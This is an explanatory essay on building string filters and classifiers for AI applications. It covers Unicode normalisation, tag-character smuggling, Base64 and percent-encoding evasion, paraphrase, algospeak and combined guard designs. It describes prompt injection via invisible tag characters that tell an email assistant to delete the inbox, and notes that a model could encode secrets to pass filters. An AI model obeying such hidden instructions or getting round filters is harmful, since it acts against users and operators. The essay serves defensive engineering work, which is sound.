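The zero-width space doesn't count as whitespace in Unicode, so `\s` doesn't match it and `silk[\s_-]*lantern` misses "silk lantern" if a zero-width space separates the words. NFKC, which replaces styled letters with ordinary ones, doesn't remove it either, but a related conversion, NFKC_Casefold, does. According to the Unicode Consortium, NFKC_Casefold normalises the text, folds case and removes the characters that programs may normally leave undisplayed. It doesn't remove control characters, such as the backspace, so a filter has to delete those separately while keeping tabs and line breaks.

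For an entry in English, the filter can delete every invisible character from its own copy of the message. For some other languages it can't. The Unicode Consortium advises search programs to ignore joiners and non-joiners in general, but warns that they can affect spelling, above all in Indic scripts. Its security standard gives three examples:

- In Persian, the same six letters mean "names" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one.
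- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner.
- The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner, and removing it changes the appearance of "Sri" so much that the standard calls the result unacceptable.

If a company blocked the Persian word for "a letter" and its filter removed non-joiners, the filter would also block the word for "names". If the filter kept them, it would miss messages in which people had left the non-joiner out. A workable rule is to remove joiners between Latin letters, where they don't affect meaning, and to decide for each entry in other scripts whether to remove them. The Unicode Consortium defines narrow contexts in which user names and similar identifiers may contain joiners, and a filter could use those contexts to decide which joiners to keep.

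Some emoji also need joiners. A woman, a joiner and a laptop form a single emoji of a woman at a computer, which splits into two emoji if the joiner is removed. Removing it hardly matters in a copy used only for matching, but it changes the message if the filter passes that copy on.

### Hidden text in tag characters

Tag characters can spell out whole sentences. Each letter, digit and punctuation mark of basic English text has a tag version whose code point is 917,504 higher. For example, "s" is 115 and its tag version is 917,619. The English flag emoji consists of a black flag, the tag letters "gbeng" and an end marker. Outside flag emojis, tag characters are invisible, but many language models can read them.

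AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. The visible text of a message is harmless, but invisible tag characters spell out an instruction to delete the inbox, which the assistant may obey. AWS recommends removing these characters before the text reaches the model. This turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black ones, which AWS considers a minor loss.

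In Java, removing tag characters once may not be enough. Java stores each tag character as two halves. If a complete tag character sits between the two halves of another, deleting it joins the outer halves into a new tag character, just as deleting "silk" from "sisilklk" leaves "silk". AWS therefore repeats the removal until the text stops changing, and deletes any unpaired halves. However, its Java sample looks for unpaired halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it would also delete 2,048 rare Chinese characters.

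Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can block such text instead, by describing tag characters as a denied topic. AWS warns that this method can't clean the text and may cause false positives. It suggests two topics, but all five sample phrases for the second encode variation selectors, not tag characters. Checking the code-point range in the application's own code is simpler and exact.

A more selective approach is to look for invisible characters where they have no purpose. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes a definition of such "misplaced" characters for Unicode 18.0. It covers tag characters outside a valid flag, variation selectors that don't follow a suitable character and, in most cases, the same invisible character twice in a row. Under the proposal, programs would show misplaced characters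 as a missing symbol instead of ignoring them, to reduce security risks such as prompt injection. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* describes revised text on variation sequences and security, but doesn't mention this definition.

The proposed tests would detect a hidden sentence without mistaking the English flag emoji for one. They wouldn't detect a single zero-width space inside "silk", so a filter still has to remove zero-width spaces before matching.

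### Decoding before matching

An encoding rewrites the whole text by a fixed rule and may leave none of the original letters in place. Web addresses use percent-encoding, which writes a byte as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. A space becomes "%20", so `silk[\s_-]+lantern` doesn't match "silk%20lantern".

Email attachments and images inside web pages often use Base64, which takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 characters. "silk lantern" becomes "c2lsayBsYW50ZXJu". Adding that string to the blocklist doesn't help much, because putting a space before the name changes the encoding to "IHNpbGsgbGFudGVybg==", which has no group of four characters in common with the first version. Capitalizing letters in the name also changes the encoding.

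A filter therefore has to decode the text and search the result:

1. It looks for strings that could be encoded. For Base64, `[A-Za-z0-9+/]{16,}={0,2}` finds runs of at least 16 permitted characters.
2. It decodes each one and discards the result if it isn't readable text.
3. It searches what remains for blocklist entries.
4. It looks for further encoded strings in the decoded text and repeats the process, up to a fixed limit.

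The first step selects a lot of innocent text, such as "internationalisation", whose 20 letters are all valid Base64 characters. The second step discards nearly all of it. Sixteen random Base64 characters decode to 12 bytes, and the chance that all 12 are ordinary English letters, digits, punctuation or spaces is about one in 147,000. With a minimum of eight characters, the chance rises to about one in 380, so a lower minimum catches shorter names but sends more nonsense to the matcher.

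The filter's Base64 decoder should accept text with incorrect padding. Base64 text often ends in one or two equals signs, which pad the last group of characters. In AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, one sample string has one equals sign too many and another lacks the two it should have. A strict decoder would reject both, although a model can probably read them. The filter can avoid this by removing any equals signs and adding the correct number before decoding.

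A filter that decodes messages needs limits because people can encode a text several times. For example, "%2520" decodes to "%20", which decodes to a space. With four decoders and three rounds of decoding, a filter may have to check 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 decoded versions of a message. Base64 text shrinks by a quarter when decoded, but one megabyte of compressed data can expand to about a gigabyte, so a filter that unpacks files also needs a limit on total size. When a message exceeds a limit, the operator faces the same choice as when a regex match times out.

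A filter can catch some encoded terms without a decoder. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so the project name always becomes "fvyx ynagrea", and the operator can add that string to the blocklist. Otherwise the filter would have to decode every message, since any text could be ROT13.

### Why decoding can't be complete

AWS advises against trying to decode every input. A sender can nest encodings or mix them with ordinary text, decoding takes computing power, and product codes and program code can look encoded. AWS instead lets encoded prompts through and checks the model's reply, because it considers the reply to be what matters, however the prompt was written. A separate check blocks requests for encoded replies.

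False positives are a weaker objection to a blocklist than to a filter that blocks anything that looks encoded. A product code causes a false positive only if it happens to decode to "silk lantern", which is extremely unlikely. Checking replies can also miss a leak. If an employee asks in Base64 when the project launches, the model may answer "In May", which contains nothing for a word filter to match. AWS gives no error rates for either approach.

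The objection about coverage is harder to answer because a filter can try only the decoders it has. A capable model may read Morse code or an encoding that the filter's developer never thought of, and a sender can explain a new code in the message itself.

Blocking all unreadable strings would close part of this gap, and AWS describes how to do so for organisations that can't accept encoded content. But file fingerprints, order numbers and embedded images are also long and unreadable. If 20,000 messages in a million contained such a string and ten of them hid something harmful, only 0.05 per cent of the blocked messages would be harmful. Such a rule may suit a service that answers questions about opening hours, but not a coding assistant. AWS recommends testing such rules on legitimate text that looks encoded.

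### The order of the steps

The cleaning steps work best in this order: decode, strip invisible characters, normalise, fold case, match. Suppose an employee pastes "SIL%E2%80%8BK%C2%A0Lantern" from the address of an internal web page. "%E2%80%8B" is a zero-width space and "%C2%A0" is a no-break space. The table shows the correct order and one that strips before decoding:

| Step | Decode first | Strip first |
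|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decode: SIL(zero-width space)K(no-break space)Lantern | Strip: no change |
| 2 | Strip: SILK(no-break space)Lantern | Decode: SIL(zero-width space)K(no-break space)Lantern |
| 3 | Normalise: SILK Lantern | Normalise: SIL(zero-width space)K Lantern |
| 4 | Fold case: silk lantern | Fold case: sil(zero-width space)k lantern |
| 5 | Match | No match |

Stripping invisible characters before decoding percent-encoded text fails because each one is still written as percent signs, letters and digits. Converting the text to lowercase before decoding would break Base64, which is case-sensitive, so an encoded project name would no longer decode correctly.

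Running the steps once can fail, even in the correct order. A Japanese keyboard may produce a wide percent sign, "％", which the filter can't decode until NFKC replaces it with "%" in step 3. The filter should therefore repeat the first three steps until the text stops changing or it reaches the limit, before folding case and matching. It also has to strip, normalise and fold the blocklist entries in the same way.

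The filter should search the original text as well as the decoded version. The file path "projects/silklantern/budget2026" contains only characters that Base64 permits, so a decoder may turn it into nonsense. If the filter searched only the decoded version, it would miss a name that was readable in the original.

### Keeping the original and checking what the model receives

Cleaning destroys information that a reviewer may need. After the last step, a name copied from a web address and one that somebody deliberately disguised both become "silk lantern". The operator also needs the original text to rerun old messages through an improved filter. The security company SecureLayer7 points out that hidden text doesn't appear in logs viewed normally, so the log should show invisible characters in a visible form, such as "SIL<8203>K".

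A filter is reliable only if it checks the same text that the model receives. The Unicode Consortium describes the general problem, in which a security program misses prohibited text in an alternative form and a later program treats that form as the prohibited text. For example, a filter might delete tag characters from its own copy, find nothing and send the original to the model. If those characters spelled "silk lantern", the model would receive the name even though the filter had deleted it before searching.

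Sending the cleaned copy to the model closes this gap but damages ordinary messages. For example, it would change the Persian word for "a letter" into the word for "names". It is better for the application to first remove only characters with no legitimate use, such as tag characters outside flag emoji, and send the result to the model. The filter can then clean further copies of that text as thoroughly as needed and use them only for matching.

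The check also has to come after any step that joins or changes text. If a form has separate fields for "silk" and "lantern" and the filter checks each one on its own, it misses the name that the application puts together for the model. Deleting invisible characters after the filter has run can likewise restore a word that was broken up when the filter checked it. The Unicode Consortium advises against deleting the code points reserved for programs' internal use, because deleting characters can cause security problems. It suggests substituting a visible replacement character, which keeps the two halves of a word apart.

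## Paraphrase, and combining string filters with classifiers

Cleaning a message can recover a disguised name, but it doesn't help when the sender paraphrases the name. An employee who asks "How late is the programme named after a cloth lamp?" is referring to "silk lantern" without using either word in any spelling. The main argument against relying on string filters alone is based on this kind of rewording.

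### The argument from form and meaning

The argument has three premises:

1. A string filter decides from the characters of a text alone.
2. People can express one meaning in indefinitely many ways.
3. A pattern broad enough to match most of those wordings also matches a lot of harmless text.

If all three are true, a string filter meant to catch a particular meaning must either miss many messages that express it or block many that don't.

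The first premise is true by definition. To catch the employee's question, the filter would need an entry for those particular words.

The question also supports the second premise. With five words for the project (such as "programme" and "initiative"), four for the material and three for the lamp, there are 60 versions of this one description. An operator could list them all, but another employee might write "the thing Priya's team is launching in May". Anyone can add another detail to a description, so the list of possible descriptions is open-ended.

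How well the third premise holds depends on the vocabulary. The regex `(cloth|fabric).{0,30}(lamp|light)` catches the question about the cloth lamp, but it also matches "Does this fabric come in light blue?" and misses the question about Priya's team. The premise holds here because the words for lamps and cloth are common. It is weaker for technical subjects such as virology, which are hard to write about without using their technical terms.

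Like a string filter, a classifier receives only the text. But developers train it on many wordings, so it can often recognise others that nobody listed. It still can't supply facts that are missing from the text. "The silk lantern is late" could refer to a project or a parcel, and no filter can determine which without more information about the sender or the conversation.

### When the wording is the secret

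The argument assumes that a reworded message does as much harm as the original. But some secrets lose their value when reworded, and for those a string filter can be nearly enough.

An access key for a cloud service works only if every character is correct, so a paraphrase of it is useless to a thief. Keys from one provider often share a prefix and a length, so a single regex can match even keys the provider hasn't issued yet. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. A filter that verifies this digit after a regex match can discard about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. To stop a model from repeating a memo word for word, a company can search the model's output for long runs of words from the memo, which rarely occur elsewhere by chance.

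A code name belongs with these cases if the company mainly wants to hide the name. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models of the same name. Their guard also uses word lists and regexes for slurs and patterns of personal data, and classifiers for harmful or erotic content.

Whether a string filter is enough depends on what a rewording would give away:

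| What the company wants to protect | A rewording | Does it give the secret away? |
|---|---|---|
| An access key | "The key for the billing server" | No |
| The exact text of a memo | A summary | No |
| The project's name | "The programme named after a cloth lamp" | Partly |
| The content of a memo | A summary | Yes |
| The launch date | "Just before the summer holidays" | Yes |

In the last two rows the secret is a fact, which can be worded in many ways. A string filter also needs a distinctive string. Passwords that people choose have no common format, so a filter can only look for exact passwords, and the company then has to protect the list of them. A silk lantern is an ordinary product, so a filter for the code name "silk lantern" will flag shoppers. The company could avoid most of those false positives by choosing an invented word as its next code name.

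A capable model can get even an access key past a string filter by encoding it or spelling it out. String matching is therefore most reliable against accidental leaks, such as an employee pasting a configuration file into a chat.

### How communities replace banned terms

After press criticism in 2012, Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began altering the spelling. *Thyghgapp* examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see what happened in these communities after the restrictions. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts with altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community.

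This doesn't prove that the ban made anyone worse, because the people in most distress may have been the most likely to adopt the new tags. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations. Blocking alone removes a chance to offer support to people looking for it.

*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that users later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A blocklist then has nothing to match, and a text classifier may not help either if the meaning is in the picture.

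TikTok users have developed a wider range of substitutes. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) groups them by technique and asked users which ones they had used in their own posts. The first three columns follow the study:

| Technique | Original | Substitute | What a string filter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding spaces or symbols | crack | cr a ck | Remove them before matching |
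| Changing the sound | drugs | droogs | Allow small differences, or add an entry |
| Combining parts of words | dead | unalive | Add an entry |
| Using other words | LGBTQ+ community | alphabet mafia | Add an entry |

Cleaning helps only with the first technique and some cases of the second. For the rest, an operator has to learn the new term and add it to the list. "Unalive" is a fairly good entry because it has few other uses, though it will also flag people asking for help. Ordinary words are poor entries because they match too much harmless text. The study records "shrek work" as a substitute for "sex work", and an entry for "shrek" alone would flag every discussion of the film.

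Many people who use these substitutes aren't trying to cause harm. A user who writes "alphabet mafia" may be describing friends and expect a filter to react to the usual term. The users' answers show only what they believed about TikTok's moderation, which may differ from the words it acted on. But the belief is enough to change how people write, so false positives can make a list less useful even for the messages it was meant to catch.

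*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined how users of Roblox, a gaming platform, adapt their language. Roblox replaces text it considers unsafe with hash signs. The researchers searched chat transcripts for runs of three or more hash signs, then read the surrounding messages for signs of evasion. They selected the cases they expected to be most informative, so the study can describe how users adapt but not how many do. Roblox often masks only part of a message, which inadvertently shows the sender which words to change.

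There is a limit to how much a euphemism can be disguised, because readers have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of coded language about Covid-19 misinformation, at several levels of disguise. Stronger disguise made the text harder to detect but harder to understand. The results partly fit S-shaped curves, in which added disguise has a small effect at first, then a large one, then a small one again.

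The study used seven language models instead of human participants, and all the text was in English, so the results may not carry over to real communities. The trade-off also applies mainly to messages written for strangers. Two employees who agree to call the project "the Tuesday thing" will understand each other, but a filter that sees only their messages can't be expected to identify the project.

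### Translation into other languages

A translation is a paraphrase that can change every word. The Spanish for "silk lantern" is "farolillo de seda", which shares no words with the English. An entry for "lantern" would match inside the French "lanterne de soie", but an entry for the full name wouldn't.

Names often survive translation better than other words. A French employee would probably ask about "le budget de Silk Lantern". The risk is greater when someone asks a model to translate a whole memo, because the model may translate the name too.

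Some technical terms also stay the same across languages. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist for dual-use biology includes "ixodes ricinus", the scientific name of a tick. But most of the list's 6,178 terms would need translations. With one translation per term in each of 20 languages, the list would grow to more than 120,000 entries, before counting plurals and grammatical cases.

The lemmatiser that *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* describes relies on a database of English words, so it can't reliably reduce Spanish or Polish plurals to their base forms. The PLLuM guard detects whether a text is in Polish, English or a mixture of the two, then applies the appropriate checks.

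A classifier can recognise the same meaning in several languages if its developers trained it on those languages. Kocoń and colleagues trained theirs on Polish data, so good results in Polish don't show how well it would handle Finnish.

### What classifiers add

A classifier gives a text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold. According to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), services run by model providers usually withhold a reply if its risk score is above the threshold and otherwise send it to the user. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

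Some classifiers are language models. According to *Opir* (2026), Llama Guard pioneered this approach. Its developers took a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and trained it further to judge whether a text is safe under a written policy.

A written policy can cover meanings that no list could. The company could describe the silk lantern project in the policy and tell the model to block any question about it. The model might then recognise "the programme named after a cloth lamp" and even "the thing Priya's team is launching in May". But the policy would contain confidential details, so the company would have to trust whoever runs the classifier.

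Classifiers can still miss most of the text they are supposed to catch. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on 23 categories of risk drawn from the social network X. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Average recall | Recall in its worst category |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76.8% | 34.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 73.0% | 20.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 50.0% | 6.9% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 26.6% | 8.6% |
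| Azure Content Safety | 12.1% | 0% |

Recall alone can't show which classifier is best, because one that flagged every post would score 100 per cent. The test may also have been unfair to some of them, because a social network's rules cover much more than the four categories in Microsoft's sample request for Azure (hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence).

NVIDIA's two Aegis models differ mainly in how they treat ambiguous text. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) explains that NVIDIA's training data has a "Needs Caution" category for such text, which the permissive model treats as safe and the defensive model treats as unsafe. The defensive model's recall was 23 percentage points higher, so how developers label ambiguous text can matter a great deal.

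People can evade classifiers too, so adding one reduces the problem of rewording but doesn't remove it.

### What classifiers cost

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a classifier with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 trillion operations for a 1,000-token message. Some newer classifiers are much smaller. *Opir* lists GLiGuard, which has 300 million parameters and would need about 600 billion operations. A string filter using the Aho–Corasick algorithm needs only a few thousand steps for the same message.

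The delay a user notices also depends on when the check happens. In the first of its two modes, the PLLuM guard checks the model's reply only once it is complete, so a user whose reply takes 20 seconds to generate sees nothing for at least that long. If the reply fails, the guard can have the model revise it and then check the new version.

In the second mode, the guard checks each sentence before displaying it. The user sees text sooner, but the guard can't correct a reply that is already partly on the screen. If a later sentence fails, the guard stops the reply and shows a refusal.

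Some classifiers let the operator choose between speed and a more careful judgement. NVIDIA released one in 2025 that can either return a quick verdict or write out its reasoning under a customer's own policy. The second option takes longer because the model generates the reasoning as well as the verdict.

False refusals are another drawback. Kocoń and colleagues tested their harmful-content classifier on 6,902 texts, about half of them unsafe. Its precision was 91.3 per cent and its recall was 93.6 per cent, which means it wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the neutral texts. Its precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where unsafe texts are rarer.

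A classifier is also harder to correct than a list, because it has no entry to delete. The operator can raise the threshold or retrain the model, but either change affects other messages too. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* adds that services run by model providers often lack transparency, so a customer may not be able to find out why a message got its score.

### Blocking and escalating

A string filter can come before a classifier in two ways. It can block every match and send the remaining messages to the classifier. Or it can escalate, sending only its matches to the classifier and letting everything else through.

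Suppose an operator adds a classifier to the filter from the earlier example, which caught 60 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. The classifier catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent. If the two make their errors independently, these are the results for the same million messages, 1,000 of them harmful:

| Design | Harmful messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped | Messages the classifier checks |
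|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 600 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 |
| List blocks, classifier checks the rest | 960 | 14,935 | 994,405 |
| List escalates to classifier | 540 | 50 | 5,595 |
| Broader list escalates to classifier | 882 | 799 | 80,900 |

When a match on the list is enough to block a message, a harmful message gets through only if both the list and the classifier miss it, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.1). But the false positives add up, because either filter can block a harmless message. The list also saves almost no computing, since the classifier still has to check more than 99 per cent of the traffic.

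When the list escalates its matches to the classifier, nearly all the false positives disappear and the classifier has few messages to check. But a harmful message gets through if either one misses it. Even a perfect classifier could stop only 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages, because it would never receive the other 400.

A broader list, shown in the last row, reduces that loss. It catches 98 per cent of harmful messages and flags 8 per cent of harmless ones. On its own it would block 79,920 harmless messages, which few operators would accept, but the classifier clears almost all of them.

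A list that blocks messages should therefore contain only entries whose matches are almost always harmful, while a list that escalates them can include doubtful entries. An operator who changes a filter from escalating to blocking without removing the doubtful entries will block many innocent messages.

In practice, the list and the classifier often make errors on the same inputs. A harmless article full of alarming medical terms may trigger both, which would push the false positives above the numbers in the table. A message in a language that neither handles will get past both, so the blocking design may miss more than 4 per cent.

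The classifier also has to cover the kind of content the list sends it. If the company escalated every mention of the code name "silk lantern" to a classifier for violence and hatred, the classifier would clear them all. For a code name, the list should either block the message directly or send it to a person or model with information about the project.

### Guards for live messages

NVIDIA's guardrail for its Cosmos video models first checks each prompt against a blocklist. According to a description quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the list's entries match only whole words. If nothing matches, a classifier called Aegis Defensive checks the prompt for 11 kinds of harmful content, including violence, weapons and harassment. The classifier can block a prompt that avoids every listed word, but it never checks the harmless prompts that the list has already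 blocked.

The guardrail also has a classifier that checks the frames of the finished video instead of the user's words, and rejects the whole video if it classifies any frame as unsafe. A violent scene described in unusual language still looks violent on screen, so this classifier can catch paraphrases that passed the first two checks. It runs only after the system has done all the computation needed to generate the video.

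NVIDIA says its testers have annotated more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs, but it doesn't give error rates for the list or for Aegis. Readers therefore can't tell how much the list adds to the model that follows it.

In Azure AI Content Safety, the `haltOnBlocklistHit` setting controls whether the classifiers score a message that matches a blocklist. If it is `true`, the service returns the match without running them. Messages without a match always go to the classifiers.

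Stopping early saves little if few messages match, and it hides information. With the setting at "false", an operator can see that a message about silk lantern was also threatening, and the application can treat it differently from a question about the budget. Microsoft's C# and Java samples set it to "true", while its Python and JavaScript samples set it to "false", so two developers who copy the samples can get different results from the same list.

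The PLLuM guard applies its lists, regexes and classifiers to both prompts and replies. Before these checks, another component replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders. An independent ethics board wrote a test of 1,600 items, 1,000 of which the guard was supposed to stop:

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 89% | 95% |
| Adversarial (designed to get around the guard) | 97% | 92% |

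The developers also report that the guard cut unsafe replies to about a tenth while keeping the system helpful on 94 per cent of harmless queries. All these scores are for the whole guard, so they don't show what the regexes contribute. As with the harmful-content classifier, precision would be lower in ordinary use.

### Filtering training data in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of biology terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a classifier. The classifier received 8.42 per cent of documents in the main training phase, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase.

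The list included "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "microcephaly", which appear in many harmless articles. On a test set of labelled scientific documents, it had a recall of 98.0 per cent and a precision of 58.3 per cent.

The number of documents in the test implies that it included papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The technical terms must usually have survived the rewriting, or recall would have been much lower. But the model wasn't trying to avoid those terms, whereas someone trying to get past the filter would be.

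A second test added web pages. The list's recall was 98.2 per cent and its precision fell to 44.0 per cent. But the list had already flagged all the added pages, so it couldn't miss any of them, and its recall on ordinary web pages remains unknown.

The classifier then filtered the escalated documents. At the threshold the researchers chose, it removed 4.96 per cent of all documents in the final phase, a little over half of those it received. At a much higher threshold, it removed 2.02 per cent.

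The researchers trained models on data from different combinations of the two stages. The biology score is the average on two versions of a test of dual-use knowledge, where lower is safer and guessing gives about 25 per cent. The general score is the average of four other tests:

| Main phase | Final phase | Biology score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
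| List alone | List alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List alone | List and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List alone | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Every filter removed most of the knowledge that lifted scores above guessing. Adding the classifier to both phases raised the general score by almost two points compared with the list alone, and the biology score by less than one. With a single model in each row, differences this small could be due to chance. The list alone did surprisingly well, probably because the subject has a specialised vocabulary. A list would probably do less well on a topic without one, such as "persuasive lies".

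The researchers estimate that building and running both filtering stages added only 0.83 per cent to the total training computation. Running the classifier on the main phase accounted for about 0.2 per cent, and would have taken up to 2.6 per cent without the list. Judged by computation alone, a developer could reasonably skip the list and classify everything.

The overhead of filtering was higher when measured in time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is about 18 per cent of the roughly 15,600 it took to train one model. Filtering probably used the processors less efficiently, since looking up strings and moving documents involves little calculation.

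The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing material. They could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Removing a subject from the training data therefore doesn't replace checking the messages and documents a model receives later.
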